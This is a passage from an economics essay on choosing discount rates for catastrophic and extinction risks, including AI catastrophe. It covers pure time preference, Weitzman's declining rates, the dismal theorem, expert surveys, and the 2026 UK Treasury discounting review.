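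The argument works better for a recoverable collapse because survivors could use the savings, although a disaster that destroyed much of the economy would probably destroy much of the fund too. It is weaker for a permanent loss of control, because people who had lost control of their world might not control its investments either.

Market returns should influence when to spend on safety, but they do not determine the value of what prevention saves. At a 5% return, £10 billion invested now grows to about £16.3 billion in ten years. Waiting therefore buys more safety if a pound of safety research in ten years will reduce the risk by more than about three-fifths as much as a pound does now, provided the danger does not arrive first.

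### The democratic argument

Governments spend their citizens' money, so perhaps they should also use their citizens' discount rate. Freeman and Groom quote a version of this argument by the economist Deborah Lucas. She writes that market prices reflect information about preferences, scarcity and expectations, and that outsiders can check them. Using a rate built from an economic model instead leaves an important part of the decision to analysts with limited accountability. The same objection applies to an official who sets δ at zero because philosophers recommend it.

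Beard and Kaczmarek give market rates a different moral role. They treat the interest rate as a collective judgement about how much people gain by using resources over a longer time. In their view, it is fair to ask people today to pay for a project if its future benefits exceed that rate, but a project that falls short exploits the present generation merely because it comes first.

Interest rates, however, don't give everyone's preferences equal weight. A saver with £10 million influences them far more than one with £1,000, and people who are not yet born have no influence at all. The rate also depends on what Beard and Kaczmarek call the marginal saver, the person who at that rate is indifferent between saving and borrowing. Her choices concern her own consumption, so they don't show what she thinks a government should do about a danger to everyone. For example, a man who borrows on his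 credit card for a holiday may still vote for pandemic defences that will mostly benefit his grandchildren.

The democratic argument is therefore strong for ordinary projects, which citizens both pay for and benefit from. For extinction, it supports asking citizens what they want done about it, which is a different question from what interest they require on their savings.

### How much the present would have to give up

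If δ is zero, a long future can outweigh the present in almost any decision. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a person who doesn't care when she consumes and whose investments always grow. Her best plan is to invest as much as she can and keep waiting, so she becomes very rich while living in poverty. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed mathematically that a planner who ranks infinitely long futures by certain rules that seem reasonable must favour earlier benefits to some extent.

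To put numbers on Arrow's example of an investment that only the present generation can make, suppose that people have an income of 100 every year. For each unit they give up this year, income rises by 0.01 in every later year. If the future lasts T years and people give up x this year, a planner who sets δ and h to zero chooses x to maximise u(100 − x) + T × u(100 + 0.01x). The table shows the share of this year's income that the planner would take.

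| Length of the future | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 years | 90% | 68% | 53% |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 78% |

In the most extreme case, people live on 1% of their income for a year so that later generations can have 101 instead of 100. With an h of 0.1%, the answers are about the same as for a 1,000-year future. Setting δ at 1.5% solves the problem, because each unit's later benefits then add up to about 0.67, which is less than its cost, so the planner invests nothing.

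People who keep δ at zero can reply that η should limit the sacrifice. Saving usually makes later generations richer, and a high η means that moving a pound from a poorer generation to a richer one does little good. Suppose that investments earn a return r of 5% however much people save. Under the Ramsey rule, the planner lets consumption grow at (r − δ − h)/η a year, which requires saving a share (r − δ − h)/(ηr) of income. With δ at zero and h at 0.1%, the planner saves 98% of income when η is 1, 49% when it is 2 and 33% when it is 3. Raising δ to 1.5% while leaving η at 1 lowers the share only to 68%.

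So the reply works well when saving compounds, but less well in Arrow's example, where the benefits spread so thinly that no later generation becomes rich. A high η also has awkward implications for the present. Beard and Kaczmarek recount how Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor raised this objection with Nordhaus. If η is 3 and one person has five times the resources of another, an extra pound is worth 125 times as much to the poorer person. Transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would then do good even if more than 99% of it were lost on the way, yet few economists who favour a high η propose taxes to match.

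Beard and Kaczmarek would put the concern for equality into δ instead, because they regard η as an empirical fact about how much people enjoy extra consumption. For extinction, that choice has the strange result that the deaths of people in 2200 would count for less because those people would have been well off.

The weight of an AI catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether the planner limits the sacrifice by raising η or δ. The growth term drops out for extinction, so raising η still leaves deaths in 2200 with nearly full weight, while raising δ to 1.5% reduces the weight of those deaths by more than 90%.

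Arrow's worry applies to AI safety. If δ is zero and h is 0.1%, cutting this year's risk of extinction by one in a thousand is worth a full year of everyone's welfare, which could justify taking a great deal from people today. At a welfare discount rate of 1.5%, the same cut is worth about 24 days of everyone's welfare. That would still justify a very large programme, but it limits how much people today can be asked to give up for the future.

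### Favouring one's own generation

Those who defend discounting by appeal to special ties have to explain why anyone should care more about a stranger's children than about that stranger's great-grandchildren. Mogensen answers by treating everyone now alive as a single community. For that community, as Beard and Kaczmarek quote him, "there are no strangers, present or future", only closer and more distant descendants.

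The philosopher Harry Lloyd bases a similar preference on shared responsibility, which people alive at the same time have because they can influence much the same events. In his example, Betty is trapped in a bunker and can stop only one of two missiles. One will hit a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will hit a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Lloyd thinks she has a stronger duty to the first town. A discount rate of only 0.26% a year would give the same answer. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared responsibility can justify this preference. In their example, a divorced father shares more duties with his former wife than with their daughter, but if both were trapped in a fire, he should save the daughter.

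Even if ties justify some partiality, they do not justify a constant yearly rate. A δ of 1.5% counts a newborn girl's welfare at seventy as about a third of her welfare today, though she will be just as much her parents' child. It also counts people in 2500 for less than a quarter as much as people in 2400, though both are strangers to everyone now alive. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, adds that discriminating between generations means discriminating between people alive at the same time. If each later year of birth reduced a person's weight by 1%, pain felt by someone born in 2026 would count for a third less than the same pain felt on the same day by someone born in 1986.

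Special ties to people closer to us would justify giving future people's welfare a weight that falls quickly at first and then levels off. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues report that one philosopher uses the Confucian idea of "differentiated love" to support a positive rate that falls to zero within a few generations. Suppose that people give full weight to the next 50 years, half weight to the following 50 and a tenth to everything later. With h at 0.1%, extinction today would then be a loss equal to about 160 years of present welfare, more than half of it from the years with the lowest weight. At a constant welfare discount rate of 1.5%, the loss would equal 67 years. The argument from special ties therefore gives less support to ignoring the distant future than the usual formula does.

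### What the experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues tried to find out which of these arguments specialists accept. They surveyed 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals between 2000 and early 2014, asking each for long-term values covering more than a hundred years. They analysed 197 responses, of which 185 included numbers. Nesje and colleagues later sent the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written on the subject, and 29 replied.

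| | Economists: median | Economists: mean | Philosophers: median | Philosophers: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Elasticity, η | 1 | 1.35 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.27% | 2.4% | 2.27% |
| Weight on ethics rather than market returns | 70% | 61.5% | 80% | 78.5% |

The economists' median forecast for growth was 1.6% a year. They recommended rates from 0 to 10%, but more than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable. They agreed much less about δ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% chose 0.1% or less, but a few very high answers raised the mean. Four-fifths thought that both ethics and market returns should count in setting the rate. Those who relied entirely on market returns tended to recommend a rate two percentage points higher than those who relied entirely on ethics.

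Most respondents did not get their recommended rate from the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own δ, η and g into the formula, the median result was 3%, one percentage point above the median recommendation. The written comments suggest some reasons. Economists who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than the rest, and for those who mentioned environmental scarcity the difference was about one point.

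The philosophers' figures rest on very few people, since only 15 of the 29 gave any numbers. The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91% of philosophers were comfortable with a rate of 2%, and Nesje and colleagues say that all but one were. Together, these figures imply that about eleven people answered. In the published version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje and colleagues caution that the apparent agreement hides important differences over ethics. Many of the philosophers preferred to think about rights and duties, and one recommended a δ of zero for wrongful harm to later generations.

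Freeman and Groom ran a newer survey for the Treasury in early 2026. Of 109 people who answered a question about the basis for the British rate, 68% preferred social welfare, 10% preferred market returns and 22% were unsure. Among the 14 academic specialists invited to advise Freeman and Groom, 43% were unsure. Anyone could take part and respondents could not choose a mixture of the two, so the survey is a weak guide to expert opinion, but it shows little support for using market returns alone.

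None of these surveys supports applying 2% to extinction. Drupp and colleagues asked for a rate to apply to the cash flows of public projects, so 2% is a consumption discount rate. The answers on δ are more relevant to a loss of welfare. At the economists' median of 0.5%, a loss of 1,000 units in 200 years counts as 369 today, compared with 19 at 2%. Even 0.5% may overstate the support for pure impatience. Nesje and colleagues found that the most common reason respondents in both professions gave for a positive δ was the risk that humanity might not survive, so part of the 0.5% is probably h.

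## The view that the rate should fall with the length of the horizon

Stern and Nordhaus each applied one discount rate to every future year. Many economists now think the rate should be lower for distant years, mainly because nobody knows what the right rate will be. In the survey that Freeman and Groom ran for the Treasury, 80% of the 80 people who answered this question wanted the rate to vary with the length of the project. Cropper, Freeman, Groom and Pizer (2014) note that the UK and France already use declining schedules.

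### Averaging the factors instead of the rates

Suppose the long-run return on capital will be either 1% or 7% a year forever, with even odds. A loss of 1,000 units in 100 years counts as 368 today if the rate is 1% and about 1 if it is 7%, which averages to 184. Discounting the same loss at the average rate, 4%, gives 18, about a tenth as much.

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the second calculation is the right one. A planner should average the discount factors and then find the single rate that gives the same result. In this example, the effective rate falls from about 4% next year to 1.7% at 100 years and 1.2% at 300. (These figures use continuous compounding.)

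| Years ahead | 1,000 units at 1% | 1,000 units at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 932 | 961 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 905 | 497 | 701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 607 | 30 | 318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 368 | 0.9 | 184 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 50 | almost 0 | 25 | 1.2% |

The rate falls because compounding shrinks the 7% case's contribution to the average present value. By year 100, that case supplies only about a four-hundredth of the average. The rest comes from the 1% case, which is cut in half because it has only an even chance of being true. That halving happens once, whereas a higher rate would reduce the value every year. Weitzman proved that the effective rate always approaches the lowest possible rate as the horizon lengthens, provided that none of the possible rates is negative.

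The change is largest when a planner compares two distant dates. Weitzman observed that hardly anyone thinks a cataclysm 400 years from now matters much less than one 300 years from now, although ordinary discounting implies that it does. At a constant rate of 4%, the later disaster counts for about 1/55 as much as the earlier one. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the later disaster counts for more than a third as much.

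Weitzman's argument requires the uncertainty about returns to last. If returns only fluctuate around a known average, good and bad decades mostly cancel out and the effective rate hardly falls. He imagined that some new "photon-based technology" might bring growth well beyond what the optimists of the 1990s expected, or that people a century later might be crowded, polluted and disappointed. He also assumed that the project is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff doesn't depend on which future occurs. These assumptions are reasonable for a sea wall but not for a programme that might determine whether civilisation survives.

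### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

Christian Gollier, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, ran the same calculation forwards and concluded that the rate should rise with the length of the horizon. A pound invested for a century grows to £2.72 at 1% and to £1,097 at 7%, for an average of about £550. A project that costs £1 today would therefore have to return £550 to match it, which is a rate of 6.3% a year. Over 300 years the rate is 6.8%, and over longer horizons it approaches the highest possible return. Under Weitzman's method, the same project needs to return only £5.42 after a century.

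Gollier and Weitzman settled the matter together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They explain that neither original argument had a rigorous justification. Both methods add up pounds from different futures as if a pound did the same good in each, which is wrong if people are much richer in one of them.

If η is 1 and people save optimally, consumption today is the same in both futures, but after a century people in the 7% world are about 400 times as rich as people in the 1% world. An extra pound therefore does about 400 times as much good in the poorer world. If the £2.72 gets 403 times the weight of the £1,097, the average falls from £550 to £5.42, which is exactly Weitzman's answer.

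Weitzman's formula needs no correction in this case because an extra pound today is worth the same in both futures. At other values of η the probabilities need adjusting, but the effective rate still falls towards its lowest possible value. Gollier and Weitzman assume, without claiming it is realistic, that the true return becomes known immediately after the decision and then never changes. Their result shows which average to take, but a planner still has to decide how permanent the uncertainty is.

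### Why uncertain growth lowers the rate

Gollier and Weitzman connect the falling rate to precautionary saving, which means saving more when the future is less certain. Suppose that average income in fifty years will be either £20,000 or £60,000, with even odds. With an η of 1, an extra pound will do three times as much good in the poorer future. On average it will do a third more good than if average income were certain to be £40,000.

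The Ramsey rule can include this effect. Let m be average yearly growth and s its standard deviation, which measures how far growth typically strays from the average. If growth follows a normal distribution and each year is independent of the last, total growth over t years has a mean of mt and a variance of s²t. An extra unit is then worth e^(−η × total growth). For a normally distributed quantity X, the average of e^X is e^(mean + half the variance), so the expected worth of the unit is e^(−ηmt + ½η²s²t). The discount rate becomes

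r = δ + h + ηm − ½η²s²

The last term is the precautionary term. Economists call the result a risk-free rate because it applies to a payoff that stays the same whatever happens to the economy.

The precautionary term is tiny for ordinary booms and recessions. Freeman and Groom estimate that total British consumption has grown by 2.4% a year since 1948, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. Even with an η of 2, this volatility lowers the rate by only 0.16 percentage points at every horizon.

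Persistent uncertainty has a much larger effect. If the permanent growth rate is unknown, an error in the forecast accumulates every year, so the variance of total growth rises with t² and the deduction becomes ½η²s²t. If s, the standard deviation of the permanent rate, is one percentage point and η is 1.25, the deduction is 0.08 points at ten years, 0.8 at a hundred and 2.3 at three hundred. With a normal distribution, the deduction grows without limit and the discount rate eventually becomes negative, because the distribution includes a small chance that the economy shrinks forever.

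How fast the rate should fall depends on how persistent the uncertainty about growth is. Freeman and Groom tested several assumptions using British consumption per person since 1831, with δ at 0.5% and η at 1.25.

| Assumption about growth | Effective rate, 1 year | 75 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year is independent | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Each year slightly resembles the last | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
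| Permanent rate unknown, judged from the last 50 years | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Permanent rate unknown, judged from the main shifts in growth since 1831 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Permanent rate unknown, judged from 16-year blocks since 1831 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The year-to-year persistence that statisticians can detect in British growth is far too weak to produce a falling rate. The rate falls only if an analyst assumes that the economy might permanently behave as it did in past periods of slow growth. Two centuries of data from one country can inform that judgement about the future but can't settle it. When Freeman and Groom treated the pandemic slump of 2020 as a possible permanent state in their model, they got implausibly negative long-run rates, so they kept that version out of their main results. The judgement is even harder for growth driven by AI, because forecasts of it vary far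 more than growth does in the British record.

### Uncertainty about the welfare discount rate

The welfare discount rate does not depend on growth, so uncertainty about growth gives no direct reason to put more weight on lives lost in the distant future. But nobody knows the true values of δ and h either, and Weitzman's way of averaging applies to them too.

Suppose a planner thinks the welfare discount rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.5%. A steady future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at the lower rate and 67 at the higher, for an average of 533. At the midpoint of the two rates, 0.8%, it would be worth only 125. A one-in-ten chance of a very safe future carried so much weight in the reply to Thorstad for the same mathematical reason.

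The method is easy to defend for h, which is a fact about the world that people can assign probabilities to, but it is more doubtful for δ. Freeman and Groom describe how Weitzman applied the method in 2001 to disagreement among experts, giving every opinion equal weight, and note that later economists have questioned that choice. A person who rejects impatience altogether is making an ethical judgment, not a forecast. She could still accept the average if she thinks that ethical questions have answers and that hers may be wrong, or if she regards the average as a fair compromise between citizens who disagree.

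Another danger is that very low rates dominate the calculation. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, Weitzman shows that if pure time preference might be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected present value of continuing climate damage can grow without limit. The growth can be slow, though. If every welfare discount rate between 0.01% and 2% is equally likely, a steady future is worth about 270 years of present welfare. Lowering the bottom of that range a hundredfold, to 0.0001%, raises the value only to about 500 years. A planner can therefore allow for very low rates without having them dominate the result, as long as she gives them little probability.

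Some people want δ itself to fall with time, so that people may discount their own later welfare but not the welfare of later generations. Freeman and Groom warn that this makes plans inconsistent. In their example, δ is 0.5% for the first thirty years and zero afterwards, growth is 2% and η is 1. The government must choose between a project that pays £100 in 40 years and one that pays £125 in 50. Today the slower project is worth slightly more, at £39.58 against £38.67. Thirty years later, a new government applying the same rule to its own future would value the faster project at about £78 and the slower one at £76, and would regret its predecessor's choice even though the projects had not changed. A rate that falls because of uncertainty creates no such conflict, since a later government would change its mind only if it had learned something.

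### Catastrophes and the dismal theorem

A small chance of a large fall in consumption lowers the rate far more than ordinary recessions do. The rate falls because people have a stronger reason to save when they might end up poor. Freeman and Groom consider a 2% chance that consumption ends a decade about 40% lower than it began. This lowers the ten-year risk-free rate from 2.46% to 2.26% with an η of 1, and from 4.34% to 3.76% with an η of 2.

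A greater risk of extinction has the opposite effect because it raises h, as Freeman and Groom also point out. A government that expected AI to cause a survivable collapse should therefore save more, while one that expected extinction should save less.

The formula stops working when very deep losses are likely enough. Suppose η is 2 and consumption has a one-in-100 chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a one-in-1,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, and a one-in-10,000 chance of falling to a thousandth. An extra unit of consumption would be worth 100 times as much as today in the first case, 10,000 times as much in the second and a million times as much in the third. Weighted by their probabilities, these cases add 1, 10 and 100 times today's value to the expected value of an extra unit. If the pattern continues, the total is infinite, and almost any sacrifice today would be worth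 making to send one certain unit into the future.

Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this problem is hard to avoid in climate economics. His proof, now known as the dismal theorem, concerns "fat-tailed" distributions, in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. People learn how likely disasters are from experience, which includes few extreme ones, so even a careful analyst cannot rule them out with much confidence. Weitzman showed that the remaining uncertainty can make the expected worth of an extra unit infinite, even if η is well below 2.

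For climate change, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, which he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". To get a finite answer, he limited how bad the worst outcome could be, based on how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of it. The value of climate policy depends heavily on that limit and on how far into the tail the analysis extends. He concluded that these choices may matter more than the discount rate.

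Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" concerning the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. In the arithmetic above, the total would be finite if each tenfold fall in consumption were a thousand times less likely than the one before, because each case would add less than the last. It would also be finite with the original probabilities if η were below 1. Consumption also can't keep falling tenfold for ever, because people die when they have too little to eat. At some point the next outcome is extinction, which has to be valued separately.

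If extinction counted as an infinite loss, any programme that reduced its risk by even one in a trillion would be worth any price, and a government could not choose between AI safety and asteroid defence. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, accept lower discount rates for the far future but deny that even human extinction deserves infinite negative utility. They add that if people can learn as they go, greater uncertainty about the damage might justify either more or less action now.

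Weitzman answered Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). The basic ideas seem the right part to keep. The theorem does not prove that preventing catastrophe has infinite value, but it shows that an analyst who leaves out the worst one per cent of outcomes may be leaving out most of the expected loss. This omission is easier to see with AI than with climate change, because people who worry about AI usually name extinction as the worst outcome and estimate its probability directly.

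### Projects that act as insurance

The risk-free rate applies to a payoff that doesn't depend on how the economy does, but most projects' payoffs do. A railway earns most in a boom, when passengers are rich and an extra pound does little good. A food reserve is most useful in a famine. To allow for this, economists add a risk premium to the rate, equal to η times the covariance between growth and the project's payoff relative to its average. The premium is positive if the payoff tends to be high in good times and negative if it tends to be high in bad times.

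Freeman and Groom compare two projects that normally pay £100 million after ten years, in an economy with the 2% chance of disaster described above. One would lose £200 million if the disaster happened, and the other would pay £500 million. With an η of 1, the first has a discount rate of 3.0% and the second 1.65%. With an η of 2, the rates are 5.95% and 2.04%.

Specialists seem to agree with the direction of this adjustment, though they make it smaller than the theory suggests. Freeman and Groom report a 2023 survey by Gollier and colleagues in which economists who favour adjusting for risk gave median rates of 5% for the stock market, 3% for railways, 2.5% for healthcare and 2% for climate mitigation. Freeman and Groom would use a lower rate for projects whose benefits come when consumption collapses, and suggest that pandemic prevention probably qualifies. They would require the Treasury's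 permission each time, because otherwise every department would claim that its projects provide insurance.

Some preparations for an AI catastrophe clearly qualify. Suppose a failure of AI systems might cut consumption to a quarter of its present level, and a government stores food and medicine that people could distribute without computers. With an η of 2, each pound's worth of supplies would do sixteen times as much good after the collapse as today.

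Research that prevents the collapse makes the poor future less likely, rather than delivering goods to the people in it. Its value is the reduction in the probability of collapse multiplied by the welfare that the collapse would destroy. If η is 2 and consumption falls by three-quarters for a year, that loss of welfare is four times as large as it would be if each lost pound were valued at what an extra pound is worth today. An analyst who has compared total welfare in the two futures has already counted the insurance value, and would count it twice by also lowering the discount rate to reflect it.

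Preventing extinction is not insurance in this sense, because extinction leaves no poor survivors for whom an extra pound would do more good. The benefit comes in the futures where people live because the programme worked. The loss of welfare should be discounted at δ + h, with no risk premium, even if advanced AI also made those people very rich. In that case the programme, like the railway, would bring its benefits in good times, which usually justifies a higher rate, but that adjustment, like the growth term, is meant for extra income and not for lives.

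If people permanently lost control to AI, the answer would depend on how they lived afterwards. Aid that could still reach them would be good insurance if they were destitute. If they were comfortable but powerless, extra goods would help them very little, and prevention would be valuable because it kept them free.

### What house buyers pay for the distant future

Few bonds last longer than fifty years, so the best-known market evidence on longer horizons comes from housing. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared the prices of leaseholds and freeholds in the UK and Singapore. A freeholder owns the property permanently, while a leaseholder has to give it up when the lease ends. The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical home with a 100-year lease is therefore what buyers will pay today for the use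 of the home from year 100 onwards.

If rents grow at a steady rate g and buyers discount them at r, the gap between the price of a freehold and that of a 100-year leasehold is a fraction e^(−(r − g) × 100) of the freehold price. With rent growth of 0.7% and a discount rate of 6%, the gap would be about half of 1%. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel found that leaseholds with about 100 years left sold for at least 10% less than similar freeholds. They concluded that buyers discount housing income more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year, well below the average return on property.

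Leaseholds may also be cheaper than freeholds because their owners often pay ground rent and need permission for alterations, which would make the discount rate look lower than it is. But leases with many centuries left carry similar terms and sell for about as much as freeholds, which suggests that these terms explain little of the gap. Many British leaseholders also have the right to buy an extension, which makes short leases more valuable. This narrows the gap and makes the rate look higher.

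The assumption about rents is a more serious weakness. Researchers can infer only the difference between the discount rate and rent growth from prices, so if buyers expect rents to grow one percentage point faster, the estimated discount rate is one point higher. Buyers may also be following a rule of thumb about short leases, without having thought about the twenty-second century.

Housing is a risky asset, since rents and prices tend to fall when the economy does badly, so the rate that buyers apply to it probably includes a risk premium. For this reason, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel argued in a later paper with other colleagues that 2.6% is an upper limit on the rate for long-term projects that protect against disasters, such as climate mitigation. That supports a low consumption discount rate for defences against a recoverable AI collapse. It is much weaker evidence about extinction,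 because the 2.6% combines impatience, expected growth, risk and any chance of extinction that buyers take into account. If a buyer put the chance of extinction at 1% a year, only 1.6% would be left for impatience, growth and risk.

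## The rates governments use and their allowance for catastrophe

A finance ministry publishes a discount rate that every department uses, so a civil servant comparing a flood wall with a hospital does not choose her own δ and η. The British Treasury builds its rate from separate parts, one of which has been an allowance for catastrophe. American officials have mostly based theirs on market returns, with no such allowance.

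### How the Treasury reached 3.5%

Until 28 October 2026, British departments followed the rules in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising projects. The Treasury put pure time preference at 0.5% a year and added 1% for catastrophic risk, an allowance it calls L. It expected consumption per person to grow by 2% a year and set η at 1, which gives a growth term of 2% and a total discount rate of 3.5%.

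The rate fell for distant years because the future values of these ingredients are uncertain.

| Years ahead | Standard rate | Health and life | Standard rate with δ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 1.286% | 2.57% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.071% | 2.14% |
| 126–200 | none | none | 1.71% |
| 201–300 | none | none | 1.29% |
| 301 onwards | none | none | 0.86% |

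Each rate applies only to the years in its own row. To value a loss of 1,000 units in 100 years, an analyst discounts at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for the next 45 and 2.5% for the last 25, which gives a present value of 51. Using 2.5% for the whole century would give 85.

The last column shows a second calculation, which the Treasury required for projects longer than 50 years. Stern had argued that pure time preference is indefensible when a project irreversibly takes wealth from later generations, so departments had to show their results without it. Removing it raises the value of the loss in 100 years only from 51 to 77, because the growth term and L stay in the rate.

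The 1.5% rate for health and life omits the growth term, so it consists only of δ and L. L makes up two-thirds of this rate but less than a third of the rate for money, so the meaning of L matters much more for a catastrophe that kills people than for one that damages property.

Since 2018, HM Treasury has also limited present-value calculations to 125 years. Suppose extinction comes in 20 years, and human welfare would otherwise have stayed at today's level. Discounted at the health rates, the loss up to year 125 equals about 42 years of welfare at today's level. If the calculation continued for ever at the last of those rates, the loss would equal about 62 years, so the limit removes almost a third of the total.

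### What the 1% covers

HM Treasury describes L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as a natural disaster unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because most projects bring their largest benefits when incomes are high. The Treasury cites studies or statistics for δ, η and growth, but assumes 1% for L.

That figure cannot be a serious estimate of the chance of extinction. At 1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next century. Even Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century equals about 0.18% a year, less than a fifth of L. The Treasury's advice on foreign aid also warns that the British rate may not suit projects abroad, partly because catastrophic risk can differ a lot between countries, which could hardly be true of the risk of human extinction.

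Freeman and Groom found that L combined existential risk, the risk that individuals die and the risk that projects become obsolete, without specifying how much each contributed. This matters little for a bridge, because L lowers the value of a benefit 30 years away by about a quarter, and the bridge might well become useless by then for one reason or another.

Discounting the benefits of a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe requires treating these risks separately. A technique for testing AI systems may be obsolete in five years, but if it prevents a disaster in the fourth, the lives it saves keep their value. Births offset individual deaths, and the premium for benefits that rise with incomes doesn't apply to emergency supplies. The allowance should therefore include only background extinction risk, excluding any part that the programme would change.

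An analyst who applies L can also count the same danger twice. Suppose she has already adjusted for humanity's chance of surviving to each future year, using a risk of 1% a year. A life-year a century from now then keeps 37% of its value. If she also applies L, it keeps only 13%.

These problems have a large effect on the result. Under the old health schedule, 1,000 life-years lost 100 years from now count as 276 lost today. They would count as 550 with the Treasury's own δ of 0.5% and Stern's 0.1% for extinction, adding up to 0.6%.

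### What the 2026 review changed

The Treasury appointed Freeman and Groom in December 2025, and they published their review on 30 June 2026. This table compares the old components of the discount rate with those they recommended.

| | Old Green Book | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity, η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Growth term, ηg | 2% | 1.875% |
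| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Total before L | 2.5% | 1.875%, raised to 2% |
| L | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, which Freeman and Groom thought was too high. By itself, lowering it to 1.5% would have cut the discount rate by half a percentage point, but raising η offset most of that cut. The headline rate falls mainly because of the adjustment for rare disasters, which accounts for the extra value that savings have for people who might end up poor.

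They raised the total from 1.875% to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, including inflation-linked British government bonds, which paid 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over thirty. Their plausible range for growth was 1% to 1.75%, which excludes an AI boom, but they would want the Treasury to review the rate early if growth forecasts changed substantially.

They kept L at 1% but redefined it as a premium for the risk that a project's benefits will rise and fall with the economy. Their earlier paper, *Discounting for environmental accounts* (Freeman and Groom, 2016), had also accepted the 1% "catastrophe" adjustment but justified it on different grounds.

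The evidence only loosely supports a 1% risk premium. Freeman and Groom think the latest evidence makes it hard to support Arrow and Lind's argument that a government can ignore project risk because it spreads the risk so widely. Economic models that allow for rare disasters could justify a premium of about 0.5%. Estimates from financial markets are around 1.9%, and the answers to the review's survey came closer to 1%. The final figure is a judgement somewhere in the middle of this range.

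Departments would account for obsolescence, previously part of L, in their forecasts of a project's benefits. Individual mortality, also part of L, would no longer affect the rate. Survivable disasters now lower the rate through the new adjustment, and there is no longer a separate term for the chance that civilisation ends.

For an AI safety programme, this is probably an improvement, because the analyst has to put the probability of extinction into her forecasts, as Parfit wanted, and can't assume that L already accounts for it. For ordinary projects, the omission slightly overstates the value of distant benefits, by about a fifth for a benefit a century away if Ord's one-in-six estimate is right.

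### Horizons beyond a century

Freeman and Groom recommended a flatter schedule than the old one, with a standard rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. After year 125, they recommended an explicit analysis of welfare instead of a discount rate, because small errors in the rate have large effects over such long periods. Using 3% when the correct rate is 2.5% understates a loss in 100 years by a factor of 1.6 and a loss in 200 years by a factor of 2.6.

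They would also abolish the second calculation with δ at zero. Departments would instead report undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately. That is a sensible way to present the effects of a nuclear waste site. But an explicit welfare analysis of extinction has to add up the years, which requires a value for δ, so it can't avoid the dispute over pure time preference.

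For irreversible changes, including extinction, Freeman and Groom prefer "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open. Suppose a government could license a technology that it can never withdraw, with a 95% chance of 10 units of benefit and a 5% chance of 100 units of harm. Licensing it now is worth 4.5 units on average. If waiting a year would reduce the benefit by one unit but reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 8.55 units on average, because the government would then license it only if it were safe. No ordinary discount rate would reverse that ranking. The main difficulty in applying this to AI is knowing whether a year's delay would reveal anything.

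### Would AI safety get the lower rate?

Freeman and Groom use the term "social insurance" for public projects whose benefits are largest in a steep economic decline. These projects would have a risk premium of −0.5% instead of the usual 1%. Their discount rate would start at 1.5% and fall to 1% after 30 years and 0.75% after 75.

Freeman and Groom's summary gives pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism as examples and doesn't mention AI. By their definition, an emergency food supply for use after an AI failure would qualify more easily than research to prevent human extinction.

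Freeman and Groom would also replace the separate health rate with a rising money price for life-years. They consider it an acceptable default for that price to grow by about 2% a year. Subtracting this growth from the old 3.5% rate gives roughly the old health rate of 1.5%, but subtracting it from the new 3% rate gives about 1%. A thousand life-years lost 100 years from now would then count as 563 instead of 276. If the price rose by only 1.5% a year, in line with the review's growth forecast, they would count as 345.

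An analyst should not combine this rising price with the lower rate for social insurance. The lower rate assumes the benefits come when people are poor, while the rising price assumes people are rich enough to pay a lot for an extra year of life. Combining them would make 1,000 life-years 100 years from now count as about 2,460 today.

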